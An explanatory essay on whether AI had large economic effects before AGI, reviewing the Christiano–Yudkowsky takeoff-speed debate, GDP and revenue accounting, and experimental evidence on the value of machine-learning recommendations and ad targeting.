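# Did AI become economically large before AGI, as gradualists predicted?

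## What would it mean for AI to have a large economic impact before AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a person can do. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. People who study advanced AI disagree about how long takeoff will last and how much AI will change before it. People also disagree about whether any 2026 system already qualifies as AGI. The comparisons below count every system so far as pre-AGI.

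On the gradualist view, also called slow takeoff, weaker AI will have very large effects in the years before the most powerful AI exists. *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, argues for this view. On the fast takeoff view, AI's effects will be comparatively small until the most powerful AI arrives, and the change will be abrupt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds this view and expects world GDP to stay on its usual trend until then.

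The written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) over that essay helps explain why the argument came to focus on the size of AI's early effects. Both men expect a superintelligent AI to remake the world quickly, so they have little to disagree about after that point, and Christiano placed their disagreement in the years before. If he is right, governments and companies will have some experience with strong AI systems before they meet the most powerful ones. Yudkowsky doubted that the experience would help much, and pointed to the slow official response to Covid. The two views also imply different revenue, investment and output in those early years, which anyone can check before superintelligence arrives.

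### Defining the speed of takeoff

Authors have used "slow" and "fast" differently. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. Christiano defined the terms by world output, the value of all final goods and services the world produces in a year. His takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Such a takeoff could be over in less than a decade, which makes it moderate on Bostrom's scale.

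An economy must grow about 19% a year to double in four years. At the 3.1% growth that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts for 2026, doubling would take about 23 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, checked how often past economic growth would have failed a test of this form. He searched estimates of world output going back to prehistory for any doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less, and found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling that took 24,000 years or less. It doubled again between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. By this measure, a fast takeoff would have no precedent in the last five thousand years. But the figures for both cases are little better than guesses, and the earlier case coincides with the arrival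 of agriculture, the sort of upheaval people have in mind when they imagine AGI.

Tom Davidson defined takeoff by what AI can do rather than by economic output. In a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on the report, he expected this to take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The post calls "slow" a poor name for such a takeoff, since progress can be continuous and still very fast.

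A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that AI could improve gradually for years while the economy barely changes, so doubts about AI's effect on the economy count only against a slow takeoff that has economic consequences. Anyone testing the gradualist view on economic data therefore has to decide which data count as an effect.

### From valuation to consumer surplus

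Arguments about AI's economic size use six kinds of figure, which can differ enormously for the same product. Ordered from farthest to closest to the benefit people get, they are valuation, capital spending, revenue, value added, GDP and productivity, and consumer surplus.

Suppose an accounting firm pays an AI company $100 for a month's use of a tool, which does work that had been costing the firm $300 in wages (ten hours at $30). The AI company spends $20 of that $100 on electricity and $40 on new chips, and keeps $40 for its staff and owners.

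An AI company's valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, based on the profits they expect over many years. If they value it at 20 times its yearly revenue, a customer expected to keep paying $100 a month adds $24,000 to the valuation. The valuation also changes with interest rates and investors' mood. When a company raises money, investors who buy a few percent of the shares set the price for all of them. A high valuation is evidence of the profits investors expect, which may not arrive if customers cancel.

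Capital spending is the $40 for chips. It is a firmer figure than a valuation because the company has spent the money and the chips exist. But it is a cost, and it would be $40 whether the tool worked well or nobody used it.

Revenue is the $100 the firm paid. It shows that an outside customer thought the tool was worth at least that much, or hoped it would be, since a firm trying out a useless tool pays the same price. AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually from one month, scaled up to a year. Here the run rate is $1,200, though the firm has so far paid $100. Adding up revenue across companies counts some money twice. The AI company pays $20 of the $100 to its electricity supplier, so the two companies together report $120 in revenue from a customer who spent $100.

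Measuring value added avoids the double counting. A firm's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other firms, and this is what counts towards GDP. The AI company's value added is $80, which is its $100 of sales minus $20 of electricity. The calculation doesn't subtract its chips, because national accounts treat equipment that lasts for years as investment. The electricity supplier adds $20, assuming for simplicity that it buys nothing from other firms. The accounting firm sells its clients the same service as before but now buys $100 more from another company, so its value added falls by $100.

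The three changes sum to zero, so the sale left GDP unchanged, leaving aside the production of the chips. Total income was also unchanged, because staff lost $300 in wages while the firm's owners gained $200 in profit and $100 went to the AI company and its electricity supplier. If the firm had bought a licence lasting several years, statisticians would have counted it as investment and the $100 would have entered GDP at once, so the form of a contract can affect measured GDP.

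GDP rises when the ten freed hours go into new work. If the staff find work that produces another $300, GDP rises by $300 minus whatever the people and machines behind the tool would otherwise have produced. If they would have produced the full $100, the gain is $200. Finding that work may take months or years, and it depends on employers who have nothing to do with AI.

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise earlier. The firm produces the same accounts with ten fewer hours of work, while the AI company adds only a few hours, so output per hour rises even while the former staff are out of work. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. It accounts for the chips as well as the hours, so it is closer to the pure gain in efficiency. Both measures are hard to interpret in national data, where a recession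 that closes the least efficient firms can also raise output per hour.

Consumer surplus is the most users would pay for a product minus what they do pay. The accounting firm would have paid up to $300 but paid $100, so its surplus is $200. Because the buyer is a business, the $200 first appears as profit. If rival firms buy the same tool and competition lowers everyone's fees by $200, the gain passes to clients and becomes consumer surplus in the strict sense. The $200 doesn't include the loss to the staff, who earn $300 less until they find other work.

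When the buyer is a household, the surplus never enters GDP. Someone who pays $100 for a tax-filing tool that is worth $300 to her adds $100 to consumer spending, and the other $200 of value isn't counted in the national accounts. A free chatbot generates no sale, however useful it is. Surplus is the closest of the six to the benefit itself, but it is also the hardest to measure because no transaction records it. Economists have to estimate it, for instance by asking people how much they would accept to give up the product.

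The effect of the chip purchase on GDP also depends on where the chips are made. If a factory in the AI company's country makes them, the $40 order adds $40 to that country's GDP as investment, provided the factory would not otherwise have made something else. If the AI company imports them, statisticians add $40 under investment and subtract $40 under imports, so the purchase adds nothing to domestic GDP. The $40 counts toward the GDP of the countries that made the chips. World output, the AI company's $100 of revenue and the accounting firm's $200 saving are the same either way.

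A country can spend heavily on AI while much of the measured output appears elsewhere, which matters particularly when reading American figures. The IMF expects AI investment to support US growth in 2026, but it expects the large import content of that investment to offset the boost, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). The upgrades in the same forecasts were especially large for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

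### The scale of world output

Economists have no agreed threshold for a large impact, so it helps to compare dollar amounts with total economic output. In October 2026 the IMF forecast world output above $128 trillion and US output of $32.64 trillion for the year, according to Visual Capitalist's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* had forecast world output of $126.3 trillion. The table uses the October numbers.

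| Amount in a year | Share of world output | Share of US output | Time the world takes to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0008% | 0.003% | 4 minutes |
| $100 billion | 0.08% | 0.3% | 7 hours |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3% | just under 3 days |
| $10 trillion | 8% | 31% | 4 weeks |

These shares use market exchange rates, which suit companies that report in dollars. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF's April figure for world output is $222.8 trillion, and every share of the world total shrinks by more than two-fifths. The shares also compare a sum with the size of the world economy and don't measure how much AI has contributed to it. In the accounting firm example, the $100 corresponded to a GDP effect of zero at first and $200 or more later.

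In a world economy of $128 trillion, $1 billion is a good business but too small to notice in world output. A sum of $100 billion would make a well-known industry but would still be less than a thousandth of the total. At $1 trillion, AI would begin to matter for growth, because a world economy growing at 3.1% adds about $4 trillion of real output in a year. Christiano's four-year doubling would need about $24 trillion of extra output in its first year, so even $10 trillion of new output in a single year would fall well short.

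A slow takeoff would not necessarily show up in GDP long in advance. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers a simple case where AI is a perfect substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that doubling begins, AI output is only 1/81 of human output, or about $1.6 trillion in today's economy. Two and a half years before that, it is about $100 billion.

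With human output held flat, the world economy grows by about 2% in the first of the four years, then by 7%, 20% and 50%. Over the four years it grows by a factor of 1.98, which just fails Christiano's test. If human output also grows at an ordinary 3% a year, the economy passes easily. This case assumes that AI output triples every year and that AI is a perfect substitute for people, which few technologies are. But under these assumptions, it takes only six and a half years to go from a $100 billion AI sector to an economy that doubles in a year, and for most of that time AI would have had very little visible effect on GDP.

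## What did each side predict, and what did its view rule out?

Christiano's 2018 essay starts from two premises. The first is that people will build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI before they build the very powerful one, because worse versions are easier to make. The second is that the slightly worse version would have almost as much effect on the world, including on economic growth and military capabilities. If both premises hold, the most powerful AI will arrive in a world that earlier AI has already changed enormously.

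Christiano expected AI that could make world output grow by something like 50% a year to arrive before AI that could double it in a year, probably by years rather than months or decades. He described the rival view as one in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%.

Investment connects these premises to the economy. Christiano argues that if a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth someone's while to raise $5 billion for an AI that could merely transform the world. That investor would have collected six months of absurd profits. The same reasoning applies to someone with $2.5 billion half a year before that, and so on back to ordinary products. The argument depends on three conditions, all of which Yudkowsky rejected: investors must notice each opportunity, a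 system trained on half the budget must still be worth a good deal, and customers must be free to buy what it produces.

Christiano spent much of the essay answering arguments for a sudden jump. He thought the best of these was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar although only humans have built an industrial civilisation. He replied that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness, so usefulness could increase suddenly as a side effect of something else. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful from the start, so he expected early, weak versions of AGI to be far more useful than a chimp. He also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Companies are slow to deploy today's AI and would deploy a very powerful one quickly, so he reasoned that they should take an intermediate time to deploy a system in between. He considered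 nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to his pattern.

Christiano expected gradual progress but still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 summary of the dispute.

### Turning doublings into growth rates

Under Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output should come before the first one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. AI Impacts also quotes the second part. A doubling time of *n* years corresponds to a steady annual growth rate of the *n*th root of 2, minus 1. The last column of the table applies each rate to the $128 trillion that the IMF forecasts for 2026.

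| Growth per year | Time to double | Extra output in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (the IMF's forecast for 2026) | 23 years | $4 trillion |
| 5% (Yudkowsky's figure for the years before AGI) | 14 years | $6 trillion |
| 9% | 8 years | $12 trillion |
| 10% | 7 years | $13 trillion |
| 19% | 4 years | $24 trillion |
| 41% | 2 years | $53 trillion |
| 100% | 1 year | $128 trillion |

The 9% row matters most for spotting early signs, because it is the lowest rate in the gradualist forecast. It is still about three times today's growth. During the exchange, Christiano looked up past figures and found growth of 4% a year for 1995–2000, 5.5% for 2006–07 and 3–4% since 2010.

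We will learn the result of this test late. If world growth jumped to 9% next year and stayed there, the eight-year doubling would not be complete until the mid-2030s. Christiano's forecast can't fail until output doubles within a single year, because until then a four-year doubling could still come first. Ordinary growth in the meantime is compatible with both views.

Yudkowsky was willing to argue on these terms if a system that consumed the solar system in a few days would count as the first one-year doubling, and he thought it massively overdetermined that no four-year doubling would come before that. A commenter who preferred to judge takeoff speed by the ordinary meaning of the words wrote that his probability of a fast takeoff would be about 85% under the doubling test, partly because the world could change a great deal before AGI without a complete four-year doubling.

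### How large Christiano expected the industry to become

The money figures come mostly from a September 2021 chat in which Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over Yudkowsky's objections to the essay. They resumed the following week with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing surprises such as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as evidence for his view but refused to say what he expected next. So Christiano offered his own numbers, most of them off the cuff.

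At the time he estimated spending at around $10 billion a year on AI research and development and around $100 billion on computer hardware research. Yudkowsky had just argued that investment could grow rapidly only if there were some way to earn huge profits from AI that bureaucrats couldn't block. Christiano answered that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue "pretty seamlessly", just by redirecting technology companies' existing research and development. On this view, AI could reach that level without transforming the wider economy.

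Christiano also described a much larger industry when Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would fail if things felt crazy in AI and the world ended less than four years later. Christiano said that by "crazy" he meant hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google alone on automating AI research. Chip manufacturing would expand massively and bid up the prices of its inputs. Speculative rises in the valuations of AI companies would fund putting a significant fraction of world output into AI research, hardware research and new computing clusters. He was betting on spending of trillions of dollars a year, mostly in the hope of future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Steel production would probably stay flat, because all the new industrial capacity would go into computers.

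He said Google was already about 1% of the US economy, and that in this scenario Google and its peers would be more like 10–20%. In 2026 dollars that is $3.3 trillion to $6.5 trillion. He didn't say whether he meant revenue or value added, so the range is hard to test precisely. A week later he said he expected hardware and software, including both manufacturing and research, to make up 10–20% of GDP when AI takes over the work of improving AI. He thought a visiting alien accountant would value the companies involved at 80% of GDP or more.

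Christiano's forecasts of trillions of dollars have no dates. They describe the last years before AI automates its own development, whenever those come. An industry of $100 billion a year is therefore evidence against him only if the decisive systems are close. He did say explicitly that a transformed solar system in 2025 would have meant his assumptions had failed.

He thought it "very likely" that world output would grow 10% in some single year "before doom", though he worried that this might happen too late to help anyone prepare. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, and a commenter later suggested doing so by requiring output in some year to exceed 110% of output in every earlier year. Under that rule, if output fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 105, the 16.7% rise wouldn't count.

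Christiano's view mainly ruled out sudden wealth from AI. He argued that if someone could end the world out of nowhere, then products earning $100 billion a year should also come out of nowhere, and he didn't expect either. In comments after publication in late 2021, he said the crazy part of the opposing view was somebody spending $1 billion and then generating $100 billion a year. He predicted that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had earned almost as much in recent years. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and would grow closer to twofold a year than tenfold. He applied the same reasoning to Codex, OpenAI's coding model. He also forecast that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other AI-exposed companies.

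He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending jumped from $100 billion in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year, because a project could then get far ahead before competitors had time to spend comparable sums. His forecast therefore depends on spending growing steadily, as well as on how much is spent.

### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky accepted that a worse system always comes before a better one, but denied that this tells anyone much about the worse system's effects. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor had a pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction about an hour before they had one that could, and the earlier pile was useless as a power source.

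Yudkowsky expected AI that improves itself to have a threshold like the one in a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and runs for 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves fewer than one neutron on average, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 million. Similarly, just below Yudkowsky's threshold the AI's improvements to itself would peter out, while just above it each would lead to more than one further improvement.

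A commenter objected that the analogy confuses two quantities, since the neutrons multiply but the fissile material, which sets the multiplication factor, does not. Christiano's objection was about time. He proposed measuring how long a given AI would need to improve itself explosively without human help, which both men called "foom", and he guessed that this time halves roughly every year. An AI that could do it in two hours would come about thirteen years after one that could do it in two years, so the slower system would have finished long before the faster one existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system must come first, but not that it must come more than two years earlier. If the gap is shorter, the faster system overtakes the slower one before the slower one has time to make much money.

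The two also disagreed about how much of their dispute history can settle. Christiano asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies whose impact arrived in one jump. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers, saying that their earlier prototypes were not machines that flew 80% slower than the first successful aeroplane. He also asked which cryptocurrency, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Cotra restated Christiano's position that the first flight itself was a surprise, but aircraft needed years of investment before they changed the travel industry. Christiano expects smooth progress in things many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of a mile of travel.

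Carl Shulman, another participant, added a reason to expect AI to behave like most technologies. With thousands or millions of people contributing, past innovations have mostly been small enough for their effects to average out. He thought a single enormous algorithmic leap, arriving just as AI begins to speed up its own development, would be a separate, additional miracle. Rob Bensinger, also a participant, couldn't see why data on ship sizes and bridge lengths should be much evidence about whether the first AGI has a large effect, since that depends on the physical properties of the technology. I think the historical record is decent evidence about products that companies sell to many customers, but much weaker evidence about a system that improves itself, because the only earlier example is the rise of humans.

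Yudkowsky also doubted that investors would find the right path early. He read the essay as assuming a world in which everyone knows which research leads to AGI and has already paid for it. In his experience, important technologies often start outside the main areas of investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did while large sums went into other kinds of transport. He thought somebody could spend $1 billion on the key idea before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. One commenter thought this overstated what Christiano's view requires, because a gradual takeoff rules out one big secret that unlocks everything but allows many secrets worth about $1 billion each, found by different companies.

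### Growth at 5% until the end

Yudkowsky's central forecast was that economic growth would stay at 5% a year and then everyone would die within seconds. The 5% was his recollection of the current rate, which Christiano corrected to 3–4%, so he was in effect predicting no change in the trend before then. He gave two independent reasons for this forecast.

World output is the sum of a huge number of goods, most of which pass through several stages of production. Speeding up one stage leaves the others as bottlenecks. He therefore expected GDP to be one of the hardest quantities to shift from its trend, until an AI could build its own industry without going through the existing one.

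His other reason was regulation. He said that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes very little. He thought the costs of aircraft and medical technology were also mainly regulatory, and that governments had made it illegal to build houses where they are needed. Flawless machine translation would not remove most barriers to trade and migration, because most of them aren't linguistic. A self-driving car that handles 99% of situations is almost worthless on existing roads. It could be worth a great deal in a new city with fenced roads, but nobody was building such cities.

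Christiano replied that these were the wrong industries to watch, since housing and health care would grow slowly under any account of takeoff. He expected the early growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and the contents of data centres. He expected some governments to block it but thought it unlikely that all of them would. Yudkowsky replied that governments can make the same choice without coordinating, and gave the example of immigration, where the whole developed world rejects open borders.

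Cotra pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share work among its own AI chips, and no regulator had stopped it. She expected similar freedom in research, manufacturing and shipping logistics, where the customer never sees the AI. Yudkowsky thought the use in Google's chips would soon reach its limit, while a much better Codex could contribute to many more parts of the economy. Even so, he suspected that ten times as many programmers wouldn't raise world GDP much, though he said he could more easily be wrong about that.

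His prediction about GDP depended partly on regulation. He found it very plausible that in a world with open borders and without restrictions on housing and medicine, output would double before AGI arrived, though maybe not within four years. If regulators turned out to be more permissive than he expected, AI could earn far more before AGI without contradicting his argument about thresholds.

### What Yudkowsky allowed

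Yudkowsky made his clearest statement about what the economy would not do after hearing about trillions in investment and revenue. He said that it all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and asked for something earlier to bet on. He had already granted that hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google could raise world GDP by a similar amount, because spending counts as output.

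He allowed that AI might have large sales in lightly regulated markets. His example was Bitcoin, which escaped regulators for long enough to reach a trillion dollars and use enormous amounts of electricity, and he could imagine AI doing something similar. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated business such as coding tools or AI companions, which he called "anime waifus". Asked what the world might look like after ten years without AGI, he listed self-driving cars, a far stronger Codex, and AI companions that had become both a moral panic and a hundred-billion-dollar industry. Such a world would only mildly surprise him.

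He also accepted that somebody might deploy a superhuman translator six months before the end and make a lot of money, but he didn't think that would improve anyone's chances of survival. In the later comments he allowed for large jumps in how many people used machine translation, but was less sure that any company could charge high prices for it. He guessed that AI companions would reach $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could drive without restrictions, and said he wouldn't be surprised if the Chinese market had already passed that figure.

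Two of his concessions concerned GDP itself. If output grew 10% in a year, clearly because AI had become so widespread, he would accept that this looked like the start of what he called "Paul's Prophecy". Such growth was consistent with his model. The following week he considered a case in which the production of computing power is 2.5% of world GDP and then quadruples, raising the total by about 10% (the exact figure is 7.5%). He said this growth would feel much more like part of a foom, since more chips help to build better AI.

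Yudkowsky made the concession that matters most for later evidence as he and Christiano were signing off that first night. He wrote that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research, just as Christiano expected, and the decisive system could still be an odd prototype outside the main effort. The next day he said he could also imagine, a little less easily, that the first path to a lethal AGI runs through the middle of the gold rush. Earlier on the first evening, he had seemed to nearly rule out investment on that scale. So a trillion-dollar AI industry would count against his initial economic picture but not against his view of the danger.

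### Why Christiano thought revenue might not separate them

Christiano had assumed that anyone who expected a world-ending model to appear suddenly must also expect hugely profitable models to appear suddenly. Revenue would then have been an easy test, with smooth growth favouring him and sudden leaps favouring Yudkowsky. Near the end of the first conversation, he said his main update was that this assumption was wrong. Yudkowsky expected regulation, local opposition to building and general sluggishness to stop a startling model from earning much, so he had no reason to predict leaps in revenue.

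Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the world-ending system would be the first to cross his threshold, so earlier systems need not show the jump. Christiano called the threshold models bonkers and said he would love to bet on them, but he saw few differences observable in advance. His only general way of telling whether people cared about a product had been how much money it earned.

Using income as a measure had another problem. Yudkowsky noted that when several companies sell similar coding tools, competition keeps their earnings well below the value the tools create, and better technology may not change that much. Revenue could then grow smoothly even if the gains for users came in jumps. Christiano thought usefulness would rise smoothly too, though the size of each step would depend on when companies chose to release a new version.

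In the comments, Yudkowsky summed up his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both stories begin with a period when it makes sense to forecast by extending existing trends, and both men intended to do that. Christiano accepted that they might agree about the near future, but wrote that if they did, Yudkowsky couldn't claim five years later that the world had turned out the way he said. The closest they came to a bet was over whether AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 4%.

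Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagree about the economy at the extremes. Several years of AI-driven growth at 9% or more would be very hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's expectations, and AGI arriving while the whole industry earned a few billion dollars would be very hard to reconcile with Christiano's. The statements below differ in how soon anyone could check them. Some are conditional on AGI being close, and in a few Yudkowsky claims only that something could happen, so they are nearly impossible to refute.

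| Who and when | Statement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one | A one-year doubling with no complete four-year doubling before it |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output doubles over eight years before it first doubles in two | A two-year doubling with no complete eight-year doubling before it |
| Christiano, September 2021 | World output very likely grows 10% in some year "before doom" | AI takes over or ends the world with no such year before it |
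| Christiano, September 2021 | AI can reach a few hundred billion dollars of yearly revenue by redirecting existing technology research | Revenue stalls far below that level while AI keeps improving |
| Christiano, September 2021 | In the last years before AI automates its own development, Google and its peers are 10–20% of the US economy, investment runs to trillions a year, and input prices soar | AI automates its own development while the industry is still a percent or two of the economy |
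| Christiano, September 2021 | No product earning $100 billion a year comes out of nowhere | A product goes from almost no revenue to $100 billion a year with no weaker, smaller-selling predecessor |
| Christiano, September 2021 | The value of Codex starts below $10 million a year and then doubles yearly | A jump of many times in a single year |
| Christiano, September 2021 | Nvidia can't keep its markup, and falls relative to other AI-exposed companies | Nvidia keeps its markup and outperforms them |
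| Christiano, late 2021 | Almost all AI profits come from areas that earned almost as much in recent years | Most profits come from a line of business that earned next to nothing shortly before |
| Christiano, late 2021 | Machine translation, worth about $100 million a year, grows nearer twofold than tenfold a year | Most of its growth comes in years when it more than triples |
| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | World growth stays near 5% a year until an abrupt end | Sustained growth well above trend, clearly because of AI |
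| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | World output does not double over four years before AGI transforms the world | Such a doubling |
| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | Regulation keeps AI before AGI from producing large gains in housing, medicine and transport | AI sharply cuts the cost of houses, approved drugs or travel before AGI |
| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | Trillions a year in AI investment and revenue before the end is "pretty darn prohibited" | Investment and revenue on that scale before AGI |
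| Yudkowsky, September 2021 | Within ten years AI companions could be a hundred-billion-dollar industry | Very little, since he named it only as a possibility |
| Yudkowsky, late 2021 | AI companions earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars can go anywhere | Self-driving cars with the freedom of the road come first |

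## Was machine learning already a large business before ChatGPT?

When Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts in 2021, some of the world's largest companies already relied on machine learning, in which software finds its rules by fitting data, to make money. In 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Facebook together sold about $204 billion of advertising, or about 0.2% of world output. They used machine learning to choose much of the advertising people saw. How much of the $204 billion counts as AI revenue depends on how much the companies would have earned without machine learning, and on whether predicting clicks is the kind of AI the gradualists had in mind.

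### How a prediction becomes a sale

When someone opens a web page with space for an ad, software estimates how likely that person is to click on each available ad and multiplies the estimate by what the advertiser has bid for a click. The ad with the highest result gets the space. An ad with a $1 bid and a 2.2% chance of a click is worth $22 per thousand views, so it beats an ad with a $5 bid and a 0.3% chance, which is worth $15.

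Suppose half of a site's visitors are runners and half are cooks. Runners click on 3% of the shoe ads they see and 1% of the cookware ads, and cooks do the reverse. Two shoe shops and two cookware shops each bid $1 a click. As is common in online ad auctions, the winner pays the lowest price per click that still ties the runner-up. If the site can't tell runners from cooks, every ad has a 2% chance of a click, and the site earns $20 per thousand views.

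Now the site adds a model that guesses a visitor's type correctly 60% of the time. When the model guesses "runner", the chance of a click on a shoe ad is 60% of 3% plus 40% of 1%, which is 2.2%. A shoe shop wins the place and pays the full $1 a click, because the other shoe shop has the same score. The site earns $22 per thousand views. With a model that is correct 65% of the time, it earns $23. Five more correct guesses in every hundred raise revenue by 4.5%, with the same visitors, ads and bids. A company that sells $100 billion of ads a year would gain $4.5 billion if all its auctions worked this way.

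The result depends on there being a second shoe shop. With only one shop of each kind, the shoe shop has to outbid only the cookware ad, which is worth $18 per thousand views when the model is right 60% of the time. The shoe shop then pays about 82 cents a click, and the site earns less than it did when it had no information about its visitors.

| Correct guesses | Clicks per thousand views | Site's revenue, two shops of each kind | Site's revenue, one shop of each kind |
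|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 20 | $20 | $20 |
| 60% | 22 | $22 | $18 |
| 65% | 23 | $23 | $17 |
| 100% | 30 | $30 | $10 |

In this setting, better prediction always brings more clicks, but the platform keeps the gain only if several advertisers want the same people. Otherwise the advertisers keep it, and the platform's revenue understates what the prediction model is worth.

Search advertising works the same way, but also uses the words the person typed. Shopping sites recommend products without bids. They rank products by how likely the customer is to click on or buy them, and benefit from the resulting sales. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, does this with collaborative filtering, which predicts what a customer will like from the behaviour of customers with similar histories.

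### How much revenue depends on the predictions

A firm that uses machine learning would still earn some revenue without it. Newspapers sold ads for centuries without modeling their readers, and a search engine could match ads to keywords with hand-written rules. Measuring the revenue that machine learning adds requires removing its predictions and seeing what customers do. No large platform has published a test that removes all of its predictions, but a few experiments remove an important part of them.

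On an ordinary day in the summer of 2019, Alibaba ran an experiment described in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Tianshu Sun, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It randomly divided 555,800 customers who visited the app's home-page recommendations into two groups. One group saw the usual recommendations. For the other, the algorithm couldn't use demographics or past clicks and purchases, so it recommended whatever was popular. The second group clicked on 1.1% of the recommended products instead of 4.5% and spent 81% less through the recommendations, with small, specialised merchants losing the most.

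The 81% fall was in purchases made through recommendations, not in Alibaba's total sales. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same experiment and found that spending through recommendations and search combined fell by 5%. Of every $100 that customers normally spent through the two routes, about $13 came through recommendations and $87 through search. Without personal data, recommendations brought in about $2.50 and search about $92.50, because some customers who no longer saw what they wanted searched for it. USC Marshall (2023), a business school that publicised the research, described the result as an 81% decline in purchases and didn't mention that customers could also use search, so readers could easily mistake it for a fall in total sales.

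The 5% estimate is imprecise because spending varies widely between customers. The data are roughly compatible with anything from an 11% fall to a slight rise. The number of orders varies less, and it fell by about 9%. The experiment lasted only a day, so it can't show whether customers would have adapted further or switched to another shop.

Recommendations also created some demand. The popularity-based version showed customers more than four times as many furniture and grocery products as usual, and customers then looked at 26% more of those products in search. This increase occurred even among customers who had shown little earlier interest in them. The same version recommended 91% fewer clothes, yet customers looked at 9% more clothes in search, which suggests that many already wanted clothes when they arrived.

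Many advertisers on Facebook and Instagram put a tracking tool on their websites that tells Meta, which owns both platforms, when a visitor buys something. Meta's models learn from those purchases which other people are likely to buy, and Meta shows them the ads. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) measured the value of this data to more than 70,000 advertisers. For each campaign, they withheld the ads from some users at random and compared those users' purchases with everyone else's to measure how many customers the ads had won. They then repeated the test on a small part of the same campaign's traffic, where Meta's system aimed for clicks, which it can observe on its own apps, instead of purchases.

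At the median, an extra customer cost $38.16 when the system aimed for purchases and $49.93, or 31% more, when it aimed for clicks. About 90% of the estimated differences favoured using the purchase data, and small advertisers lost more than large ones without that data. Six months after the experiment, the purchase-based ads had also produced more long-term customers per dollar, though later ads aimed at the same people may explain part of that.

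Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time. Meta could review the paper for confidential information but couldn't block its results. More importantly here, the cheaper version still used machine learning to predict who would click, so the 31% measures only the value of one kind of data. The researchers also point out that the experiment changed one advertiser's ads at a time. If every advertiser lost the data together, ad prices would change too.

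Something closer to that happened in 2021, when Apple's iOS 14.5 made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking by apps. This cut off much of the purchase data that Meta's models relied on. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite analysts who estimated that the major advertising platforms lost more than $140 billion in combined market value afterwards. Meta, which had campaigned publicly against the change, forecast in February 2022 that it would cost the company about $10 billion in sales that year, or roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. The $140 billion covers several companies and all their expected future profits, so the two figures don't measure the same loss.

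In 2015, when Netflix had no ads, two of its executives, Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt, wrote that personalisation and recommendations together saved the company more than $1 billion a year, mainly because fewer subscribers cancelled. The claimed saving was about a seventh of Netflix's revenue that year, which was about $6.8 billion. They didn't publish enough of the calculation for outsiders to check it.

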